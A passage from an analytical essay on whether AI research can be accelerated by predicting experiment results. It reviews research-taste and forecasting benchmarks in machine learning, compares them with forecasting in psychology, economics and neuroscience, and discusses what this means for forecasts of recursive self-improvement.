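A third view, between these two, is that better forecasts will speed up research considerably, but experiments will still limit how fast it moves. On this view, a good forecaster skips the experiments whose results are already clear and uses the computing power for those whose results are uncertain.

Suppose a researcher has planned ten one-day experiments and can safely predict six of their results. The researcher runs the other four, then uses the remaining six days for experiments that would otherwise have come later. The chips are used as much as before, but the researcher now gets ten answers in the first four days instead of four answers, which is 2.5 times the pace. This matches the earlier formula, 1/(1 − f), with f at 0.6. People who hold the middle view therefore accept some skipping. They doubt that f will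 approach 1, because each answer tends to raise new questions whose answers nobody can yet predict.

Information theory gives a reason to prefer experiments with uncertain results. A yes-or-no result that the researcher expects with 99% confidence provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, while a result with 50% odds provides one bit, about twelve times as much. But an uncertain experiment may still not be worth running, because its result may depend mostly on the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) or may not affect any later decision.

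### Research taste as a multiplier on computing

Forecasters of AI progress have quantified this view. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into selecting experiments, which includes interpreting their results, and implementing them. They estimate that superhuman programmers would speed up research 5-fold, assuming coding itself becomes about 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is much smaller than the one in coding because researchers still have to wait for results and decide what to run next. Selecting better experiments lets them learn more in the same time. *TastyBench*, a benchmark from December 2025, accordingly describes research taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier".

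In the economists' formula, a shortage of computing still caps the pace of progress, as the skeptics say, but better taste raises the cap. Taste multiplies K, the computing available for experiments, so doubling taste doubles the maximum pace that unlimited thinking can reach. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, that maximum rises from about 6 times today's pace to about 11 times.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, published the AI Futures Model, a new model of AI progress. In it, more capable AI systems have better research taste, and better taste speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. If this loop is strong enough, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the one before, even if nothing else improves. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends heavily on how fast taste improves, a rate that forecasters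 had until recently set by judgment.

### How TasteVal measures the multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn designed their benchmark, TasteVal, to supply a measurement. The model or person under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never sees the code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, programs the experiments and reports the numbers without drawing conclusions. It isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Other AI systems reject the Researcher's descriptions if they are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and reject the Coder's reports if they contain research advice.

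The split prevents good programming from being mistaken for good taste. It could also have made models perform worse by hiding the code from them, so Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 fill both roles. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, a difference well within the margin of error.

The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. The tasks include choosing training text, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In a published example, which is not among the eight, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection and measures how well it predicts good text in each language. Every language counts equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of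 Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, made six attempts at each task. Besides the 40 hours of computing, every attempt was limited to 120 hours of elapsed time.

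A researcher's compute multiplier is how many times as much experimental computing a second researcher needs to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model reaches 1 after 20 hours on its way to 1.5. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

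Jaffe and Sherburn combine these ratios with a geometric mean, first over attempts and then over tasks. A model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets an overall multiplier of 1, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.1. The method works poorly for models far from the expert's level, because once a model passes the expert's final score, scoring even higher no longer raises its multiplier. They therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in date: GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They then use known ratios between the references to convert the results into expert units.

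### Results and trend

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed about 43% of the expert's computing to reach the same score. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

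GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The faster rate would mean a 16-fold increase in a year, but it is based on less than a year of releases.

Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, but it finished only 1.14 times as far above a deliberately weak baseline as the expert did. Progress usually slows as an attempt goes on, so a small lead in score can take many hours of computing to gain.

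The multiplier also doesn't show where the savings came from. A researcher can save compute by predicting results, but also by starting from a better recipe or having better ideas. More thinking may also raise the multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking during experiments, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high, at 53% higher cost, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain.

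Models could match the experts' scores with less computing, even while interpreting results less carefully. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### How well the models predicted the experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of the tasks. For each experiment, they gave a model the task, the description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, and asked it to predict the new score.

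The tasks use different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. For example, if the earlier scores were 3.50, 3.40 and 3.46, the changes were 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If a model then predicts 3.38 and the actual score is 3.42, the error is 0.04, or 0.5 after scaling. They cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors don't dominate the average.

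Two simple baselines are to predict that the next score will equal the last one, which gives an average error of 0.608, or the best one so far, which gives 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated the noise floor, which is the error that would remain even for a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average result. They reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and got 0.211. The true floor is probably higher, because the Coder can also carry out the same description in slightly different ways.

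Recent models closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, which puts their error at about 0.41. They closed about 43% of the gap measured from the better rule, which predicts the best score so far. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. They fitted a curve that levels off at the noise floor, so this date assumes that models will eventually reach it.

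Prediction has thus improved gradually while the compute multiplier has risen sharply. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the error can't fall below the floor and the multiplier has no upper limit. Small improvements in prediction could also save a lot of computing if they change which experiments a researcher runs. Still, Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline when models were only about halfway to the best possible predictions. This fits well with the middle view that a researcher can become much more efficient without being able to predict most results.

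Someone had thought each of the 1,173 experiments worth running, so experiments with obvious results are probably underrepresented, which makes the test harder. But the models also saw the real scores of at least two earlier experiments from the same attempt, which makes prediction easier. A researcher who skipped a long series of experiments wouldn't have those scores. The test had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have predicted better.

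### Small tasks and familiar ideas

The tasks are easier to learn from than much of the work at AI companies, because each needs only one chip and scoring typically takes under 10 minutes. Real projects often lack a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Results from outside benchmarks are another reason for caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

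The solutions also contained little new. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some tuned a known recipe, others combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a published component. No component was classified as invented, either in these submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts invented nothing either, so the lack of invention may partly reflect what a 40-hour task rewards. But it means TasteVal measures how efficiently researchers use known methods, and past results are likely to be a good guide to those.

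These limits matter for forecasts that use the multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's other settings, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as on their tasks, and that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to solve, keep up.

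They also put their rate into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress in algorithms becomes self-sustaining under most of that paper's assumptions. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress does not become self-sustaining once experiments take more than about 30% of that spending.

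### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

Models do worse when they have to judge a research proposal without trying anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked 10 safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher scored one at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident. Other researchers favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

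The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The other models' scores could be explained by chance, including those of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to.

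*TASTE* measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy about results, because nobody ran the proposed experiments. A model that disagreed with the researchers might therefore sometimes have been right. The researchers also found the task hard. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, counting both confident and unconfident choices. They initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the online post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

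*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, found a similar weakness. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models found the topics that researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which was which, the proposals trailed the papers most on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. These ratings are again opinions about research that nobody had carried out.

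The low scores on proposals are compatible with the high multipliers on TasteVal, where a model runs an experiment, sees the score and adjusts its approach, often more than 20 times in an attempt. A researcher with mediocre first guesses can do well this way by learning quickly from each result. Skipping experiments removes that feedback, so success on TasteVal is weak evidence that a model could do without it.

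### Where the three views part

How far prediction can replace experiments depends first on its accuracy, because skipping a long series of experiments requires near certainty. A forecaster with middling accuracy could still safely skip some experiments if they know which of their predictions to trust. If identical runs give different results by chance, even the best forecaster cannot predict the result of a single run from its description alone.

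The views also differ on how often results surprise even experts. A few surprises could matter more than hundreds of routine results if they open up new lines of research, and someone who skips those experiments will miss them. Finally, forecasters learn from past experiments, so their predictions may become less reliable as research moves to new ideas. If forecasts stay accurate for those ideas, f could approach 1, as supporters of the first view hope. If they are accurate only for routine variations on known methods, researchers can skip those experiments but will still have to wait for the results of the rest.

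## How well machine learning results are predicted from a description

In most tests, a language model predicts which of two options will do better before anyone runs either one. The options may be research ideas from published papers or complete programs written by an AI agent. In a few tests, the language model predicts a number instead, such as the score a model will reach after a change.

### Choosing between published ideas

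Wen and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind from conference papers. Each question describes a research goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asks which did better. Both methods come from the same paper, because separate papers often use different settings. Language models wrote the descriptions, with instructions to leave out all results, and students checked them against the papers. The June 2025 version has 1,585 test questions.

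A model could do well on such a test because its training data included the results. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024. At least one method in every test question appeared after that date, and the system could search only for earlier papers.

With literature search but no fine-tuning (further training), GPT-4.1 answered about 52% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas raised this to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45% to 54%. An answer counts as wrong if it changes when the two ideas swap places. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than 50%, so GPT-4.1 may have had more skill before fine-tuning than 52% suggests.

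To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs from five topics in language processing and recruited five experts for each topic, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system. Counting only the best expert on each topic, identified afterward from the same answers, raises the human score to 60%.

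The system got 29 pairs right, the best experts 27 and the majority vote 22. With so few pairs, the system's score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test doesn't show that it beats a good expert. The experts also agreed little about what would work. They sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from random guessing in groups of five.

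Wen and colleagues suspected that impressive mathematics misleads people, so they looked at pairs in which the more mathematical idea lost, and found that the experts often chose wrongly. Across the full test set, the system was right on 73.8% of such pairs and on 79.7% of those in which the more mathematical idea won. The researchers then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts the system might use. For the 289 they tested, accuracy averaged 81.3% where the shortcut favored the winning idea and 68.5% where it didn't. The system probably uses some of these shortcuts, but they don't account for most of its accuracy.

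For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a model with only 8 billion parameters, which chose correctly 77.1% of the time. GPT-5, without this training, was correct 61.1% of the time. Both figures use the strict rule about swapped answers. The study had no human forecasters.

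This test protected less well against leakage than the earlier one. No idea appeared in both the training and the test set, but the two sets covered the same years, and the models' pretraining data may have included the original papers. Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, using papers from 2024 onward. Their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. This set was also harder because it included near-ties that the main test had left out. On Wen and colleagues' questions, Mule and colleagues' best model reached 67.5%, well above GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning but below the 77% of the fine-tuned version.

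### Ideas that never reach publication

Researchers seldom publish a new method unless it outperformed some alternative. A forecaster can therefore gain an advantage by recognizing which idea in a pair is newer, or which one the paper was written to promote, without understanding why it works. Wen and colleagues found that their system did about equally well whether the newer idea won or lost. But Mule and colleagues found that nearly all their trained models favored newer ideas on the pairs with the largest differences. One model, trained to explain its answers, began to justify some choices by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

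Another effect of publication is harder to correct. Researchers drop many ideas after an early failure and never write them up, so few of those ideas appear in either dataset. A forecaster can save the most computing by recognizing these failures, but models may not recognize them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and compared the judgments of 12 models with reviewers' scores for soundness. The models were too optimistic and often rated weak proposals as sound, although reviewers' scores are opinions rather than experimental results.

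A better test uses ideas whose results, whether good or bad, nobody has published. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons between such an idea and its baseline, and it got 21 right, or 63.6%. The margin of error is about 16 points, so guessing could have produced this result. If most of the new ideas had failed, always choosing the baseline would also have scored well.

Such tests are rare because somebody has to carry out every idea. The ideas Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours each to carry out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts each spent over 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea.

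### Choosing between programs

AI agents produce failures much more easily, and their logs record both bad and good results. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18,438 pairs formed from 895 programs in such logs. The programs covered 26 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Since agents had written the programs for the study, the programs' scores could not have been in any model's training data, though public advice about the competitions might have been.

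Zheng and colleagues gave language models a task, two programs and a written summary of the data, and asked which program would perform better. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, while a rule that always chose the more complex program scored 50.8%. When the researchers varied what the model could see, DeepSeek scored 56.7% from the code alone and 61.3% with the summary. Replacing the summary with one from an unrelated task removed the benefit, so the model was using facts about the data.

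Even running the programs didn't always show which was better, because agents normally judge a program by its validation score, measured on data held back from training, while the competition ranks it on a separate test set. The program with the better validation score also did better on the test set only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek's predictions beat chance by about half as much as validation scores from full runs did. Longer lists were harder to rank. When given five programs, DeepSeek put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

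In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on 1,000 pairs of programs from agents' work on 40 unreleased tasks, leaving out near-ties. The programs in each pair were two modifications of the same earlier program, and the better one was whichever led to the higher score after the agent had developed it further. The forecaster was shown earlier programs with their scores, and it chose better when it saw more of this history. Wang and colleagues also found that records of past experiments help, raising the rank correlation by 0.27.

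GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right 65% to 67% of the time. Giving all three models' reasoning to another model for a final decision raised accuracy to 69%. Accuracy rose much more when the forecaster could run small pilot experiments, for example on part of the data. It reached 78.5% with five minutes of computing, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours.

Neither study measured human accuracy on its pairs. Both used the forecaster inside an agent. Zheng and colleagues' agent wrote ten candidate programs at a time, ran only the most promising, and reached its best results in about a sixth of the time a standard agent needed. They tested it on only five tasks, and the main test had also used programs from three of them.

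Foster and colleagues ran a larger trial, with 20 tasks, ten attempts at each and 24 hours of computing per attempt. An agent that chose among 15 candidates by reasoning alone matched the ordinary agent's final score in 14.9 hours, 1.6 times as fast. After the full 24 hours, its average score was 0.711 on a scale where 1 is the best published result, compared with 0.684 for the ordinary agent and 0.729 for one that used five-minute pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so reasoning alone captured about 40% of the possible gain over the ordinary agent. The agent used reasoning only to rank the candidates, and it still ran every program it chose.

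### Predicting the size of an effect

Foster and colleagues had their forecasters compare programs because language models proved unreliable at predicting exact scores. Bansal and colleagues studied that harder task using eight past Kaggle competitions, including ones on identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each competition, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to a baseline, then two further changes to each of the resulting programs. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results. In half the requests, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that sounded reasonable but would make the score worse, so that the results would include many losses as well as gains.

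The forecaster saw the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that implemented the idea. Because the competitions are scored on different scales, Bansal and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations (σ) of all the changes on that task.

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain (√R²) | Right direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% | 0.61 |
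| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% | 0.21 |

Even the best model accounted for only half the variation. Results were similar in TasteVal, which used a different measure and placed recent models about halfway between a simple rule and the noise floor. The direction scores are more impressive, since always answering "worse" would have been right at most about 57% of the time.

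The √R² rule converts these figures into the benefit of choosing an idea by its forecast. Suppose predictions and results both follow bell curves and have correlation r = √R². If an idea's prediction is z standard deviations above average, its actual result will on average be only rz above average, because high predictions are partly error. Among ten ideas, the highest prediction and the best actual result are each typically about 1.54 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.7, choosing the idea with the highest prediction gains an average of 0.7 × 1.54, or about 1.08 standard deviations, which is 70% of the gain from choosing the best idea. This share is the same for any number of ideas.

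That figure is probably too high for ordinary research. Deliberately including bad ideas makes the results more varied, and telling a good idea from a bad one is easier than ranking several good ones. If the predictable part of the variation were half as large among ideas that people seriously hoped would work, and the unpredictable part stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32, and the share of the best idea's gain would fall from 70% to 57%. The rule also assumes bell curves, but most of the actual changes were close to zero and a few were very large.

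Every model underestimated the large effects, as the slopes show. When a change actually improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict something closer to the average. A researcher deciding whether to skip an experiment knows the prediction and wants to estimate the result. For a straight-line fit, the slope for that estimate is R² divided by the original slope, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. Its large predictions therefore tend to be too high, even though it underestimates the effects that turn out to be large. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the researcher should expect about 0.8σ.

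Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task had only about 34 ideas, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but a good average doesn't guarantee good forecasts on a new task.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The other two models barely changed. Zheng and colleagues also found that reasoning helped. DeepSeek scored 55.9% when it answered at once and 61.3% when it reasoned first. Training a model on its own reasoning is less promising. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it this way, compared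 with 77% when they trained it on the answers alone.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether a description is enough to determine a result. They had two models separately program the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by less than 0.25σ, so most were described precisely enough for their results to be predicted. All the experiments were small, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and no people made forecasts for comparison.

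### Predicting benchmark scores

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested a forecaster that is given a description of a benchmark and predicts what GPT-4 or GPT-4o will score on it, from 0 to 100. The dataset, first called PRECOG and now EVALCAST, has 2,290 results from published papers. Such predictions could help a researcher decide which benchmark to build, but they don't involve predicting the effect of a change in training.

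GPT-5's predictions of results from 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each on a smaller sample and were off by 19.6 points on average. This was only slightly better than the 21.7 from always guessing that sample's average, and worse than GPT-5.

Park and colleagues removed the benchmarks' names and all results from the descriptions. They also stopped using GPT-5's built-in web search after finding that it could identify about 70% of the source papers. They then tested GPT-5 on 79 results from newly released papers that search engines had not yet indexed. Its error was 15.0 points, nearly the same as before, so its accuracy doesn't seem to come mainly from remembering published scores. With an error that large, the forecasts are useful only for rough planning. They can separate an easy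 benchmark from a hard one, but researchers often need to detect improvements of a point or two.

### Beating experts and replacing experiments

Wen and colleagues' system outscored a panel of experts, but this is weak evidence that anyone could skip the experiments. The panel was right about half the time, so a forecaster with 55% accuracy would also have beaten it. A researcher who skips an experiment relies on the forecast being right, and the system was wrong on 16 of the 45 pairs. If its errors were independent, three forecasts in a row would all be right about 27% of the time.

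The experts were also giving quick opinions on questions they would normally settle with an experiment. A forecaster meant to replace experiments has to be compared with actual experiments, even very short ones. In Foster and colleagues' test, combining the reasoning of three leading models gave 69% accuracy, while one agent with five minutes of computing reached 78.5%.

Pairwise accuracy makes forecasters look worse in one respect, because it counts every mistake equally. Mule and colleagues' model was right on 71% of pairs whose scores differed by about one standard deviation, and on about 85% of those with larger differences. Bansal and colleagues' models also predicted direction better when the smallest changes were left out. Many of the mistakes are therefore between options of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the result.

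But the researcher doesn't know in advance which differences are large, and some serious mistakes remain. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a change that would make a dog breed classifier worse, it proposed a stronger penalty on large parameters. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ, but it rose by 1.00σ.

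## How well results in other sciences are predicted

Psychologists and economists have collected forecasts of their experiments for years. The results are mixed, and the best scores often come from questions that are easier than predicting an open result. The comparison matters because if people or models can regularly predict results in those fields, the modest scores in machine learning may only mean that its forecasters need more practice.

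### Human forecasts of behavioral experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to alternately press two keys for ten minutes. The instructions differed in one paragraph, which gave each worker one of 18 motivations, such as a bonus for every 100 points or a comparison with other workers. Each version had about 550 workers, enough to measure their average effort fairly precisely. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

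In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with more seniority, citations or experience with the topic were no more accurate than the others. For the order of the versions alone, a typical forecaster had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the true order, while group averages reached about 0.8. The average ranking from a group of online workers reached 0.95, better than the experts' 0.83, but the workers' forecasts of the amount of effort were less accurate.

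Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it helps only if the individual forecasts contain some information about the result. It helped little with the machine learning experts in Wen and colleagues' study, whose majority vote was right only about half the time.

Experts have also been bad at predicting the results of megastudies, which are field trials that test many treatments at once on one large group of people. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a trial of 22 text messages encouraging nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients to get a flu shot. Every message raised vaccination rates, and the best one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Milkman and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported that neither experts nor laypeople had expected that message to do best. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session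 Interventions for Depression* summarizes an earlier trial that assigned 61,293 gym members to 53 programs. The best program offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout and raised weekly visits by up to 27%. Milkman and colleagues found that impartial judges could not predict which program would work best.

Picking the winner is hard, since a random guess among 22 messages is right less than 5% of the time. Luck may also have helped decide which message won. Duckworth and Milkman warn that the best treatment's measured effect is probably too high, so even someone who knew every message's true effect might pick the wrong winner if several were close. The messages were also more alike than the treatments in the key-pressing experiment, where some workers earned bonuses and others did not. Researchers choosing among several promising changes to a model are often in the same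 position as the experts who judged these similar messages.

### Betting on whether findings replicate

A replication repeats a published experiment to check whether the finding holds up. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and other economists set up prediction markets on replications. Researchers traded contracts that paid one token if the replication succeeded and nothing if it failed, so a price of 0.70 corresponds roughly to a 70% chance of success. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences.

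The markets were right about 73% of the findings, counting any final price of at least 0.50 as a prediction that the finding would replicate. Averaging the same traders' survey answers gave 66%. Both methods were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Accuracy varied between projects. The markets were right on 18 of 21 studies from *Science* and *Nature*, but on only 11 of 18 economics experiments. Predicting that all 18 economics experiments would replicate would have been equally accurate, since 11 did.

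These forecasters had a large advantage, because someone had already run each experiment once. They could see the original p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Results with low p-values are more likely to replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a starting price based on p-values alone was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the final price after trading and 72% for the average survey answer. The differences are small, but the traders evidently added little to what the original data showed.

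The markets did worse when there was no earlier result to go on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a market in which 39 participants bet on 22 new hypotheses from a social science program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. It found little evidence that researchers could predict the results, though a test with so few hypotheses could have missed moderate skill. Predicting new results is closer to what a researcher must do to skip an experiment than predicting replications, which is more like predicting whether a reported improvement will appear again in a second training run.

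### Recognizing the real neuroscience result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with neuroscientists on a test called BrainBench. The test used 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, changing the result but not the background or methods. For example, they might replace "increases" with "decreases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. Language models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise raised the human score to 66.2%.

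The models did not state a forecast. Luo and colleagues measured each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

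Memorization probably doesn't explain the scores. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts, and a small model they trained from scratch on other neuroscience papers also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the rest of the abstract.

However, unlike a research plan, the rest of the abstract was written after the result was known. The authors may have chosen background that leads up to the finding, or mentioned a brain region only because it turned out to matter. A model could use such hints without being able to predict the result from the experiment's design. BrainBench also supplies two possible results and guarantees that one is right, whereas a researcher with an open question has to think of the possible results first.

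In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models on 20 years of neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts on a reversed BrainBench, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. Models trained on normal text did about equally well. Patterns in text can reflect real regularities in how the brain works, so these models may have learned some neuroscience. But if models this small can beat the experts, a high score on BrainBench is weak evidence that a model can reason about a new experiment.

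*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was told what an advance would achieve and picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, the proposal scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real one. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it scored 49.1%, no better than guessing, and none of the other five models did much better.

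The yes-or-no questions mix uncertainty about how an experiment will turn out with uncertainty about whether anyone will publish the result by the deadline. One asked whether a method would strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without more side effects. GPT-5.4 wrongly said no, partly because so specific a finding seemed unlikely to appear in time. That reason is sensible, but it has little to do with how the experiment would turn out. Questions about actual experiments are also hard. Models were right only about 20% of the time on the 405 tasks in *SciPredict* (2026), which are drawn from physics, biology and chemistry.

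### Simulating people in survey experiments

The strongest results for language models come from social science. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers.

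Ashokkumar and colleagues described a person to GPT-4, showed it what that person would have read, and had it estimate the person's answer. They repeated this for a representative sample of people and compared the averages, as they would with real participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper on the project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

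GPT-4's training data might have included accounts of some of the experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues therefore analyzed separately the studies that nobody had published or posted online before the training data ended. The correlation remained high for these studies, so memorization alone does not explain it.

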